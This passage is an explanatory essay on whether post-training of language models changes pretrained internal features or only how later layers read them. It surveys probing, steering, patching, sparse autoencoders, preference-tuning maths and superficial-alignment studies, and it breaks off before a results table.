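# Whether post-training repurposes a language model's pretrained features or only reroutes their readout

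## Features, readouts and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the same network further so that it follows instructions, gives answers people prefer, or solves problems with checkable solutions. By the end of pretraining, the network computes many internal signals that track properties of the text, and researchers disagree about what post-training does to them. It might alter those signals or add new ones, or it might leave them mostly as they were and change how the rest of the network uses them.

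*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to reason step by step. The further-trained model sometimes backtracks, meaning that it breaks off a line of reasoning and tries another, and the base model does not. Yet the researchers found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the further-trained model backtrack when added to its own activity. Adding the direction to the base model's activity had no such effect.

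The direction may still represent what it did in the base model, something like difficulty or doubt, and only have a new effect. Or the new effect may have given the direction a new function and, with it, a new meaning. The measurements fit both readings. The paper's title describes the change as repurposing, but its text offers a more cautious conjecture that the direction may represent some more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. Choosing between the readings requires an account of what the signals are, how training shapes them, and what it would take for one of them to mean something.

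### What a feature is, and what reads it

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) outlines for philosophers how a language model works. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors for earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. In "The cat sat", the vector for "sat" starts with information about that word alone, but some layers later it may also carry the fact that "cat" came just before. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last layer. The numbers that govern these steps, called weights, are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs, whereas the vectors, called activations, change with the input.

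A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input. If v is a unit vector along the direction and a is the activation vector at some layer, the dot product v · a gives the feature's strength on that input. Early work on image models looked for features in single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers now think networks spread features over many neurons, as directions nearly at right angles to one another. This arrangement, called superposition, allows a layer to hold more features than it has neurons.

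Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the thing in the world that the direction responds to, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean either a vector or the bridge itself. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle (the internal item) and its content (what the item represents). If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, we can ask whether the vehicle stays the same while its content changes.

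Definitions of a feature also differ in how much they require. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors, and calls the notion "central yet elusive". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature only as a subspace of the activation space (a direction is the one-dimensional case) and leaves it to experiments to establish whether that subspace means anything. The second definition suits a comparison of a model before and after post-training, because one can locate the same direction in both without first deciding what it represents. This is possible only because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Separately pretrained networks share no coordinates, so a direction copied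 from one to the other would be arbitrary.

A feature's producer is the set of earlier weights that compute it, and its consumer is the set of later weights that use it. The readout is what the consumer does with the feature. For example, given the prompt "I ate these", earlier layers compute a signal that the expected noun is plural, and later layers use this signal to make "apples" more probable than "apple". A middle layer consumes some features and produces others, so the boundary between producer and consumer depends on the feature being studied. Post-training can change weights in either the producer or the consumer.

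In the backtracking experiment, the researchers added the direction directly to both models, bypassing the weights that normally produce it. The difference in outcome must therefore come from the later weights, or from the other activations that those weights combine with the added direction. Further training also changed the earlier weights, so the further-trained model may have relevant activations that the base model lacks.

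### How researchers study features

Probing is the oldest of the common methods. In the procedure described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers run the model on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, and train a separate, usually small, classifier to predict a property of the input from those activations alone. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. Goldstein and Levinstein recount a well-known case in which other researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

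A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Othello-GPT's activations might have encoded only the list of moves so far, while the probe learned the rules of the game in its own training and computed the board from the moves. Or the model might have tracked the board in one place while the probe read it from another that the model does not use. Joshi and colleagues describe this limit for refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but does not establish that the model represents refusal there, because some other concept in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, a probe that works equally well before and after post-training shows that the information survived, but not whether either model used it.

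Steering tests whether adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model writes changes its output. The direction is often a difference of means, the average activation at positions linked to a behaviour (for Ward and colleagues, shortly before the model backtracks) minus the average over positions in general. A change in output shows that adding the direction has that effect under the test conditions, but not that the activations move that way when the model shows the behaviour on its own. The backtracking direction steers well, but it makes a poor probe because it is present across most contexts and does not line up cleanly with actual backtracking. Random noise also raised the rate of the word "Wait" somewhat, although much less than the direction did. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier work with the opposite mismatch, in which a probe read a property accurately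 but steering along the same direction failed to change behaviour reliably.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces part of the activations in one run with a different value, typically one copied from a run on another input, and then continues the computation. With "I ate these", the experimenter would replace the plural signal with the singular one and see whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". When researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations in this way, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is strong evidence that the model used the information the probes had found. Patching shows that a component contributes to an output on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only route to that output or that the result will carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that looked essential on a test set but proved brittle elsewhere.

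Unlike all of these methods, sparse dictionaries don't require the researcher to pick a property or behaviour in advance. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions, the dictionary's entries, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of them. It is trained to reconstruct the original vector while using as few entries as possible. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label. The method is good at proposing candidate features, but a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well need not be the only such set, and a label that predicts when an entry is active does not show what the entry causes. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic labelling can score highly even on random structure. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which one entry may come out as several finer ones depending on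 the experimenter's settings. Nobody has a principled way to choose those settings. So when a dictionary from a base model differs from a dictionary from its post-trained successor, some of the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

### The stages of training and the signal in each

Pretraining supplies a target at every token. After "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the target is the next word in the text, "way". The loss for a passage is the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), and gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true, helpful or wise.

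Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pretraining. People write responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. The training method is the same as in pretraining, but the data are demonstrations of how to answer. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, observes that good demonstrations are hard to collect in quantity, which is one reason developers move on to training with evaluations of the model's own answers.

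In preference tuning, a rater sees two answers to a prompt x and picks one. In the classic version, developers first fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a score. They assume that raters prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is typically a shallow network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model, so it is itself a new readout of pretrained features. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. To keep the language model from overfitting to the reward model's quirks, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually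 the model as it stood before this stage.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Murphy derives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for an answer and π* is the ideal post-trained model's. The ideal model reweights the answers the reference model could already write. A rare answer can become common if its reward is high enough relative to β, but an answer with probability zero stays at zero. The formula describes only outputs, so it does not show that post-training leaves the model's internal computation unchanged. Two networks can have nearly the same output probabilities but compute them differently, and the penalty does not directly limit how far the activations move.

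Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model. It solves the same equation for r and substitutes the result into the formula for the rater's choice, where the normalising term cancels because both answers share a prompt. This gives a loss on the language model's own probabilities, −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]), where y₁ is the preferred answer. Each pair still provides only one bit of signal, which is the answer the rater preferred.

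In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the rater. It compares the model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs unit tests on the model's code, and returns 1 or 0. Not every model goes through every stage of training. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, released in January 2025, directly from a base model, without first training it on demonstrations. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem, often about eight, and scores each answer as (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the problem provides no signal for adjusting the weights towards a solution. The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. Murphy reports a general consensus that base models' pretraining data included step-by-step reasoning, and that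 reinforcement learning can expose or amplify such abilities where they already exist to some extent.

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Ward and colleagues' backtracking model is a student, and its teacher was DeepSeek-R1.

### Information, content and function

The methods for studying features establish what triggers a feature and what it affects. Content is something more. To say that a feature carries information about a property is to make a statistical claim, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure, mutual information:

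I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains after learning Y. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less surprising. This relation is symmetric and easy to satisfy. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the inks the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets.

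A feature's content is what it represents, which determines when the feature is correct or mistaken. Content differs from information in that it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her mental state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or small fox", and she would have made no mistake. Fred Dretske made the related point that, in his strict sense of "indicate", a state can indicate that a cat is there only if one is. Similarly, if a feature responds to descriptions of cats and occasionally of foxes, a probe can measure how often each happens but cannot determine whether the fox cases are errors by a feature for cats or correct responses by a feature for small furry animals.

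Yetman does not use the possibility of error as a test of representation. He argues that a driver who lines up the compass on the Toronto map backwards, and so reliably goes wrong, has the same map as a driver who reliably goes right. This resembles the first reading of the backtracking case, in which one item is used in two ways. But a mapmaker decided what the map represents, and nobody did this for a direction in Llama. If the direction has any content, something else must determine it.

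One candidate is function, meaning what an item is supposed to do. On the historical view, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured items of its kind. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin because natural selection kept ancestral glands for doing so. A damaged gland that secretes nothing still has that function, so we can call it malfunctioning. Likewise, if training kept a feature because it responded to cats, its response to a fox would be a failure, by a standard that we could not get from a probe. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is selection of the relevant kind, since weights that lower the loss persist. They concede that gradient descent, unlike mutation, does not make changes at random, but they think this does not matter. If they are right, a feature can go through several rounds of selection under different standards. Pretraining may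 have kept it because it helped to predict text, and reinforcement learning may keep it because it helps to earn a reward.

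## What would count as rerouting and what as repurposing

Post-training changes a model's weights, which can affect its features in several ways. Rerouting changes a feature's readout but not the inputs that trigger it. Retuning changes the inputs that trigger it. Post-training can also add a feature, so that the network tracks a property it did not track before. For example, an electrician reroutes a household smoke detector if she disconnects it from its siren and connects it to an extractor fan. She retunes it if she adjusts the sensor so that steam also sets it off, and she adds a feature if she installs a carbon monoxide sensor beside it.

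Repurposing is a change in a feature's function, which inspecting the weights will not reveal. Suppose a researcher changes one weight in a base model by hand, and an existing feature now makes the model apologise. Suppose post-training makes the same change to another copy of the model because apologies earned a higher reward. The two networks are now identical. But on the historical view, an effect is a feature's function only if selection favoured the feature for having that effect. So the feature may have the function of producing apologies in the trained copy, but it does not in the hand-edited copy. Retuning a feature can also leave its function unchanged. If further training makes a feature for French text respond to seventeenth-century spellings too, the feature may have the same function as before and perform it better.

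So "repurposed or only rerouted" may be a false choice. Rerouting, retuning and addition are facts about mechanism, which researchers can check by comparing two networks. Repurposing is a claim about function, and a rerouted feature may or may not have a new one. The word "only" would be justified if a new readout could never give a feature a new function, but no measurement of activations could establish that. (Some philosophers equate an item's function with whatever it currently contributes to the system. On their view, almost any rerouting repurposes.)

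Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give an early formal version of rerouting in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They credit a model with a capability f if a linear readout at some layer recovers the correct answer f(x). Fine-tuning may leave f intact and learn a small transformation g on top of it, which they call a wrapper, so that the model computes g(f(x)). In one of their tasks, a model that can count one letter in a string, say "a", has to learn to count another, say "b". In the new training data, the b's always outnumber the a's by the same number q, so the model can succeed by adding q to its old count. Its a-counter would then respond to the same strings as before but have a new use. We cannot tell from the wiring whether it is still an a-counter, which the model uses to guess the number of b's, or an unreliable b-counter.

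Theorists sometimes assume pure rerouting. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as learning a new function f on a fixed representation h. The paper justifies this partly by noting that developers often train a linear layer on frozen activations, and partly by citing work in which a linear model captures how fine-tuning proceeds. But the fixed inputs to that linear model are vectors derived from the network's gradients, so its success does not show that the activations stay fixed.

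### A model with one feature

Let h be the strength of a feature on some input and u the weight with which the network reads it, so that the output is y = uh. Post-training changes u to u′ and h to h′. Adding and subtracting u′h splits the change in output into two parts:

u′h′ − uh = (u′ − u)h + u′(h′ − h)

The term with (u′ − u) comes from the change in the readout, and the term with (h′ − h) comes from the change in the feature. If u rises from 0.2 to 1.5 and h rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the output rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The readout contributes 1.3 × 1.0 = 1.3 of that increase, and the feature contributes 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

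We could equally have added and subtracted uh′, which amounts to changing the feature before the readout. The readout then contributes 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 and the feature 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The feature's share of the total falls from about 19% to 2.5%, although nothing about either model is different. The four possible combinations of old and new parts show why:

| | Base feature (h = 1.0) | Post-trained feature (h′ = 1.2) |
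|---|---|---|
| **Base readout (u = 0.2)** | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| **Post-trained readout (u′ = 1.5)** | 1.50 | 1.80 |

The stronger feature adds 0.04 under the old readout and 0.30 under the new one. The difference of 0.26 exists only because both the feature and the readout changed, and nothing about the network determines which change it should be attributed to. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made attributes 1.43 to the readout and 0.17 to the feature, but that split is a convention.

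Here the readout accounts for most of the change in either order, so "mostly rerouted" is a fair summary. Other cases can't be fairly summarized this way. If u and h both go from 0 to 1, the entire change comes from the feature in one order and from the readout in the other. This happens when post-training adds a feature, since a new feature has no effect until something reads it.

The backtracking experiment of Ward and colleagues held h fixed and compared the two readouts, so it cannot show how much of the ordinary difference in behaviour comes from the readout and how much from a change in when the feature is active.

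To tell whether post-training has retuned a feature or only scaled it, we need to measure the feature's strength across a range of inputs. If h′ = 1.2h on every input, the feature responds to the same inputs in the same proportions as before, and it would be odd to call it retuned. If h rises on some inputs and falls on others, the feature now responds to something slightly different.

### Changes that cancel out

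Suppose that post-training doubles h on every input and halves u. The output doesn't change, but the formula gives a readout contribution of −0.1 and a feature contribution of +0.1. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states the general case. If a layer has activations h and a later linear layer computes Wh, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives the same result for any invertible matrix D, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. D can stretch, rotate or shear the activation space.

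Cain inserted such transformations into trained networks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same. But the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors, a common measure of how alike a network represents two inputs, changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's ten nearest neighbours changed too, with an average overlap of 0.72 between the old and new lists (1 would mean identical). A researcher who compared the two versions by cosine similarity would conclude that the representations had changed, although the network does what it did before.

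Some changes to a transformer's weights leave its outputs unchanged. For example, an attention head scores tokens using the product of two weight matrices, the query and key projections, so multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c has no effect on the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this rescaling does change the two matrices' gradients, which researchers often use to rank the importance of a model's parts. Kim wrote one sentiment classifier in two equivalent ways and removed 22 attention heads from each according to its gradients. The two selections differed in four heads, and the resulting models scored 50.92% and 94.84%. Using the size of gradients or weight changes to locate the effects of post-training has the same problem, because those sizes also depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model uses.

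A network can gain a feature without changing its behaviour. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) considers a new neuron whose readout is zero. The neuron changes the geometry of the layer's activations but has no effect downstream.

These freedoms matter less for post-training than for comparing unrelated networks, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Rotating a whole layer without changing behaviour would require every later component that reads the layer to change in step, which light training is unlikely to do by accident. Light training could easily rescale individual features, however, so a small drift in a feature with a matching drift in its readout is weak evidence of a meaningful change.

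### What a claim of sameness must specify

In a deep network, the readout of one layer's features forms the next layer's features, so changing a single weight can be both rerouting and retuning. Suppose feature A responds to questions about weapons and feature B responds to questions about drug doses. A later feature R, which makes the model refuse, has strength r = w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the strengths of A and B. In the base model w₂ is 0. Post-training raises it, and the model begins to refuse questions about doses. This is rerouting because B responds to the same inputs as before but has a new effect. It is also retuning because R now responds to inputs that used to leave it inactive.

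The claim that post-training only reroutes features can therefore hardly be true of every layer. Changing any weight before the last layer alters later activations on at least some inputs. Only a change confined to the final linear layer, which turns the last activations into token scores, leaves every feature's triggers unchanged. Even then, the post-trained model writes different text, which becomes its own later input, so a fair comparison requires giving both models identical passages.

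Anyone claiming that a feature stayed the same therefore has to specify the layer and the texts on which the two models were compared, and whether the feature lies along the same direction, responds to the same inputs or has the same effects when added. They also have to specify which transformations count as no change. Cain recommends using only measures that invertible linear maps can't affect, or fixing a standard set of coordinates in advance. But ignoring more transformations makes it easier for features to count as the same. If any invertible linear map is allowed, a layer counts as unchanged even when every direction in it has moved, provided that the same information is still linearly available. That standard suits claims about what a layer encodes, but it is too lenient for the claim that a particular direction survived, which we can test directly because the models share starting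 weights.

A feature can reasonably be called new if its strength in the post-trained model cannot be predicted, at least by a linear function, from the base model's activations at the same layer. The feature's direction alone can't make it new, because every direction in the post-trained model's activation space already existed in the base model's. By this criterion, a feature may be new at layer 10 even if the base model computes something equivalent at layer 15.

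### Senses of "shallow"

Researchers often call post-training shallow, but they measure this in different ways. The training may use few examples, change few weights (or change many weights in a simple pattern), change few of the model's output tokens, or leave its output probabilities close to those of the starting model. A training run can be shallow by one measure and deep by another, and none of them measures what happens to features.

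A small dataset can supply only limited information, but training can pass over it many times and adjust every weight each time. How much the network changes also depends on what the examples require it to learn. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) fine-tuned small image classifiers on 5,000 images per task. The early layers hardly changed when the labels matched those of pretraining, but random labels changed them a great deal and caused the networks to lose structure they had learned in pretraining.

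For changes to the weights, the standard example is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that such adapters make up less than 1% of a model's parameters. In the simplest case, rank one, the addition is a column vector b times a row vector aᵀ, and the layer's output for an activation x becomes

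W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

The new term measures how strongly x points along a and writes the result along b. If the model already uses the directions a and b, the term connects an existing feature to a new destination. But if a combines several properties in a way the model never did before, and b was unused, an equally small term creates a new feature. Rank limits how many such connections training can make in one matrix, but not whether they reroute existing features or create new ones.

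Output divergence is the measure developers control most directly, through the penalty in preference tuning. In the one-feature model, holding the output at 0.2 fixes only the product uh, so u = 0.2 with h = 1 gives the same output as u = 0.002 with h = 100. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out a known result for larger models that, like most language models, score each token by the dot product of a final activation vector f(x) and a vector g(y) for the token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the vectors span the whole space. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives a similar result in which the map may also include a constant shift. Both results concern the final layer, and earlier layers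 may differ in other ways.

Nielsen and colleagues then prove that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only close. They start with a model whose token vectors are all very long, so that on each input one token gets nearly all the probability. They build a second model by reassigning the same vectors to different tokens and moving each f(x) so that its length and its angle to the winning token's vector stay the same. On each input, both models give the same token a probability close to 1. They rank the remaining tokens differently, but those tokens have so little probability that the difference barely affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the token vectors get longer, the divergence shrinks towards zero, yet no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

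A penalty on output divergence therefore does not bound internal change, however large the penalty is, unless it forces the outputs to be identical. The proof shows that large internal changes are possible, but experiments are needed to tell whether post-training produces anything similar. A model that starts from the reference model's weights and takes small steps has no particular reason to rearrange its activations in this way. Still, a small change in outputs is not enough to conclude that the features changed little. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance based on log-probabilities for which closeness does guarantee similar activations, but developers penalise a different one.

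### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that post-training is shallow is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's "knowledge and capabilities", and that alignment, meaning the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, selects the formats in which the model answers people. They inferred that a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses.

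On 300 prompts, human raters judged the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. More often than not, they also preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding only 30 example dialogues greatly improved its multi-turn conversation. These results support the hypothesis less directly than they may seem to. If post-training only teaches format, a few examples should suffice, but a few examples might also be enough to change features. Zhou and colleagues trained on theirs for up to 15 passes, updating all the weights. Raters also reward style, which post-training could teach even if the hypothesis is true.

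Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the models' outputs. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 questions, always writing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. With Llama-2, the base model ranked this token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly had to do with style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on factual words, such as the name of a dog breed. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less later on.

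In this method, the base model continues an answer that the aligned model began. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model may well continue with the right answer, but it might never have begun that way on its own. Counting every position equally also hides how much depends on a few of them, because an early "Sure" or "sorry" can determine the rest of the answer. The paper's most telling result doesn't depend on counting. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt with a general instruction and three worked examples, and with it the strongest base models matched or surpassed their aligned counterparts on the researchers' evaluation. A prompt changes no weights, so pretrained features must have been enough for those tasks, but this doesn't show that the aligned models use the same features.

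### Later tests and sharper definitions

The claim that a few examples suffice did not hold up well on harder tests. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data and scored them on mathematics, coding and other tasks with objective answers. Performance kept improving as a power law in the number of examples, and they concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". This refutes the idea that training is finished after a thousand examples, but it does not show that the later examples built new features, since the readout of old features could also improve steadily.

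Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace both with program length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with access to the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that a short program that can use a pretrained model is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Fine-tuning data, adapter weights and prompts all count as parts of programs, so they can all be measured on the same scale. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested had exceeded 29.6% unaided.

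The same definition is consistent with the power law, because higher performance may need much longer programs. For the pretrained SmolLM3, accuracy on these problems levelled off only when programs reached around 6 gigabytes. After post-training, it levelled off at about 10,000 bits. Post-training thus greatly shortened the program needed for good performance, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data included training material for this benchmark, which may explain part of the reduction. Their program lengths are all upper limits, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

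Program length is a better definition of "superficial" than the original wording, but it does not distinguish rerouting from retuning. One kind of program in the study stores a few compressed examples and fine-tunes the whole model on them. The program is short because it stores so few examples, but running it can change any weight in the network.

More precise measurements of token shifts show that reinforcement learning shifts fewer tokens than one might expect from its effect on performance. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On competition mathematics, next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. The first method has no penalty for divergence from the base model, so such a penalty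 cannot be the only reason the changes are sparse. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed these probabilities at many more positions.

The team then tested whether the few shifted tokens mattered. They replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's solutions with choices from the model trained by reinforcement learning, and this progressively recovered the gains from training. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices brought its performance down to the base model's level. A small number of changed tokens can therefore account for a large change in ability, so their number is a poor measure of how much the training achieved.

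Training methods differ in how much they promote tokens that were unlikely under the base model. In the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely. *Rebellious Student* (2026), by contrast, reports that at positions with large shifts, a reinforcement-learning variant designed to encourage exploration made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did. Even this change in outputs could come from a strong new readout of an old feature.

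Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, came closest to testing rerouting. They froze every layer of a base model except the final linear one and trained an adjustment to that layer to make the model's outputs imitate an aligned model's. Every feature therefore kept its triggers, and only the last readout could change. With Llama-2 models of two sizes, the adjustment reproduced all of the aligned models' improvement on safety and toxicity tests, and on average 58% of their improvement on mathematics problems and 78% on a truthfulness test. In one problem about the price of pastries, the adjusted base model set out its working step by step like the aligned model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the aligned model got the correct $694.

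Chen and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence of deeper knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "superficial" need not be restricted to what a final linear layer can extract, and they found that training this layer alone was an inefficient way to adapt a model. If adjusting the last layer reproduces a behaviour, a new readout of unchanged features is sufficient for it, although the aligned model may produce it by other means. If the adjustment fails, post-training may have added or retuned features, or it may have rerouted existing ones in earlier layers, which the adjustment does not affect. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments on the activations of intermediate layers.

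## Experiments in which pretrained features survive and their use changes

Researchers can compare the middle layers of a base model and its post-trained version by looking for a direction that both models have, checking whether it responds to the same inputs in both, or trying to make the base model behave like the post-trained one. Matching behaviour is the weakest evidence about features, because a network may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways.

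### Reasoning steps in base models

To find their backtracking direction, Ward and colleagues collected the reasoning model's answers to 300 prompts in ten categories and had GPT-4o label the backtracking sentences. They then ran both the reasoning model and the base model on these answers and saved the activations. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the positions shortly before backtracking. Because the base model did not generate the answers, its vector reflects how it processes text in which another model is about to backtrack.

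At layer 10 of 32, the vector steered best when they computed it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Activations from the backtracking itself gave a weaker vector. This is some evidence that the signal helps cause backtracking and is not just a trace of the word "Wait". They also multiplied the vector by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, to see whether it directly favours words such as "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers favoured these words but steered less well than the base-derived vector from layer 10, which did not favour them. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through what later layers compute.

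When the researchers added the base-derived vector to the reasoning model's activations, backtracking increased about as much as it did with the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Scaling up the reasoning model's activations had less effect on its backtracking, as did adding vectors derived from deductive steps or from setting up a problem.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the match is not due to chance. But both models started from the same weights and processed the same text, so we should expect some similarity even if training had made large changes. Only about 55% of one vector's squared length lies along the other (0.74² ≈ 0.55). The rest could be a real shift during training or noise in the two estimates. Comparing vectors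 computed from two halves of the answers in a single model would show how much is noise.

The experiment provides less evidence about which inputs activate the direction. The base model's steering vector is v = m₊ − m, where m₊ is its mean activation before backtracking and m is its mean activation in general. Since (m₊ − m) · v = |v|², which is positive whenever the two means differ, the base model's activations lie further along v on average before backtracking. The method would give the same result for any set of positions whose mean differs from m. An average can also hide variation between tokens. In the reasoning model, Ward and colleagues found that the direction was sometimes active when no backtracking followed, and that backtracking sometimes occurred without it. They did not compare which inputs activate the direction in each model, so the experiment shows that both models have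 approximately the same direction, with different effects, but leaves open whether post-training changed what activates it.

They also measured backtracking only roughly, by how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared. They read the sentences this picked out and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o classified fewer such sentences as backtracking, 63% without steering and 48% at a steering strength of 12. Strong steering may therefore sometimes produce "Wait" with no change of course after it.

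The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one reasoning model, which DeepSeek had trained on another model's outputs. They also acknowledge that the direction is a poor probe and that it induces backtracking at moderate steering strengths but not at small ones, which led them to suspect that several signals combine to produce the behaviour. They present the result as an existence proof, not an explanation of how the model reasons.

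The paper uses the word "repurposed", but its data show only a changed readout, which is rerouting if the triggers stayed the same. An ICML workshop lists the work under a slightly different title, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, which makes a stronger claim. A mechanism for backtracking would include the steps that lead from the direction to the behaviour. The base model did not backtrack in response to the direction, so the experiment found only an input to such a mechanism in that model.

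The base model may still be able to backtrack by some other route. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models can carry out reasoning steps in general. They first sorted about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' answers into types of step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder with an unusually small dictionary of 5 to 50 entries and treated each entry as one type.

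They then looked for a vector in the base model for each type. They gave the base model the beginning of a reasoning model's answer and added a trial vector to its activations a little over a third of the way through its layers. They used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the base model gave a higher probability to the reasoning model's next sentence. They also trained one vector on random stretches of reasoning to capture features common to all of it, such as writing in the first person.

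To solve a new problem, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, the autoencoder identifies from the reasoning model's activations which type of step is due, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. It tries several strengths and keeps the candidate token to which the reasoning model gives the highest probability. No weights change. Venhoff's team measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

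recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they obtained these results:

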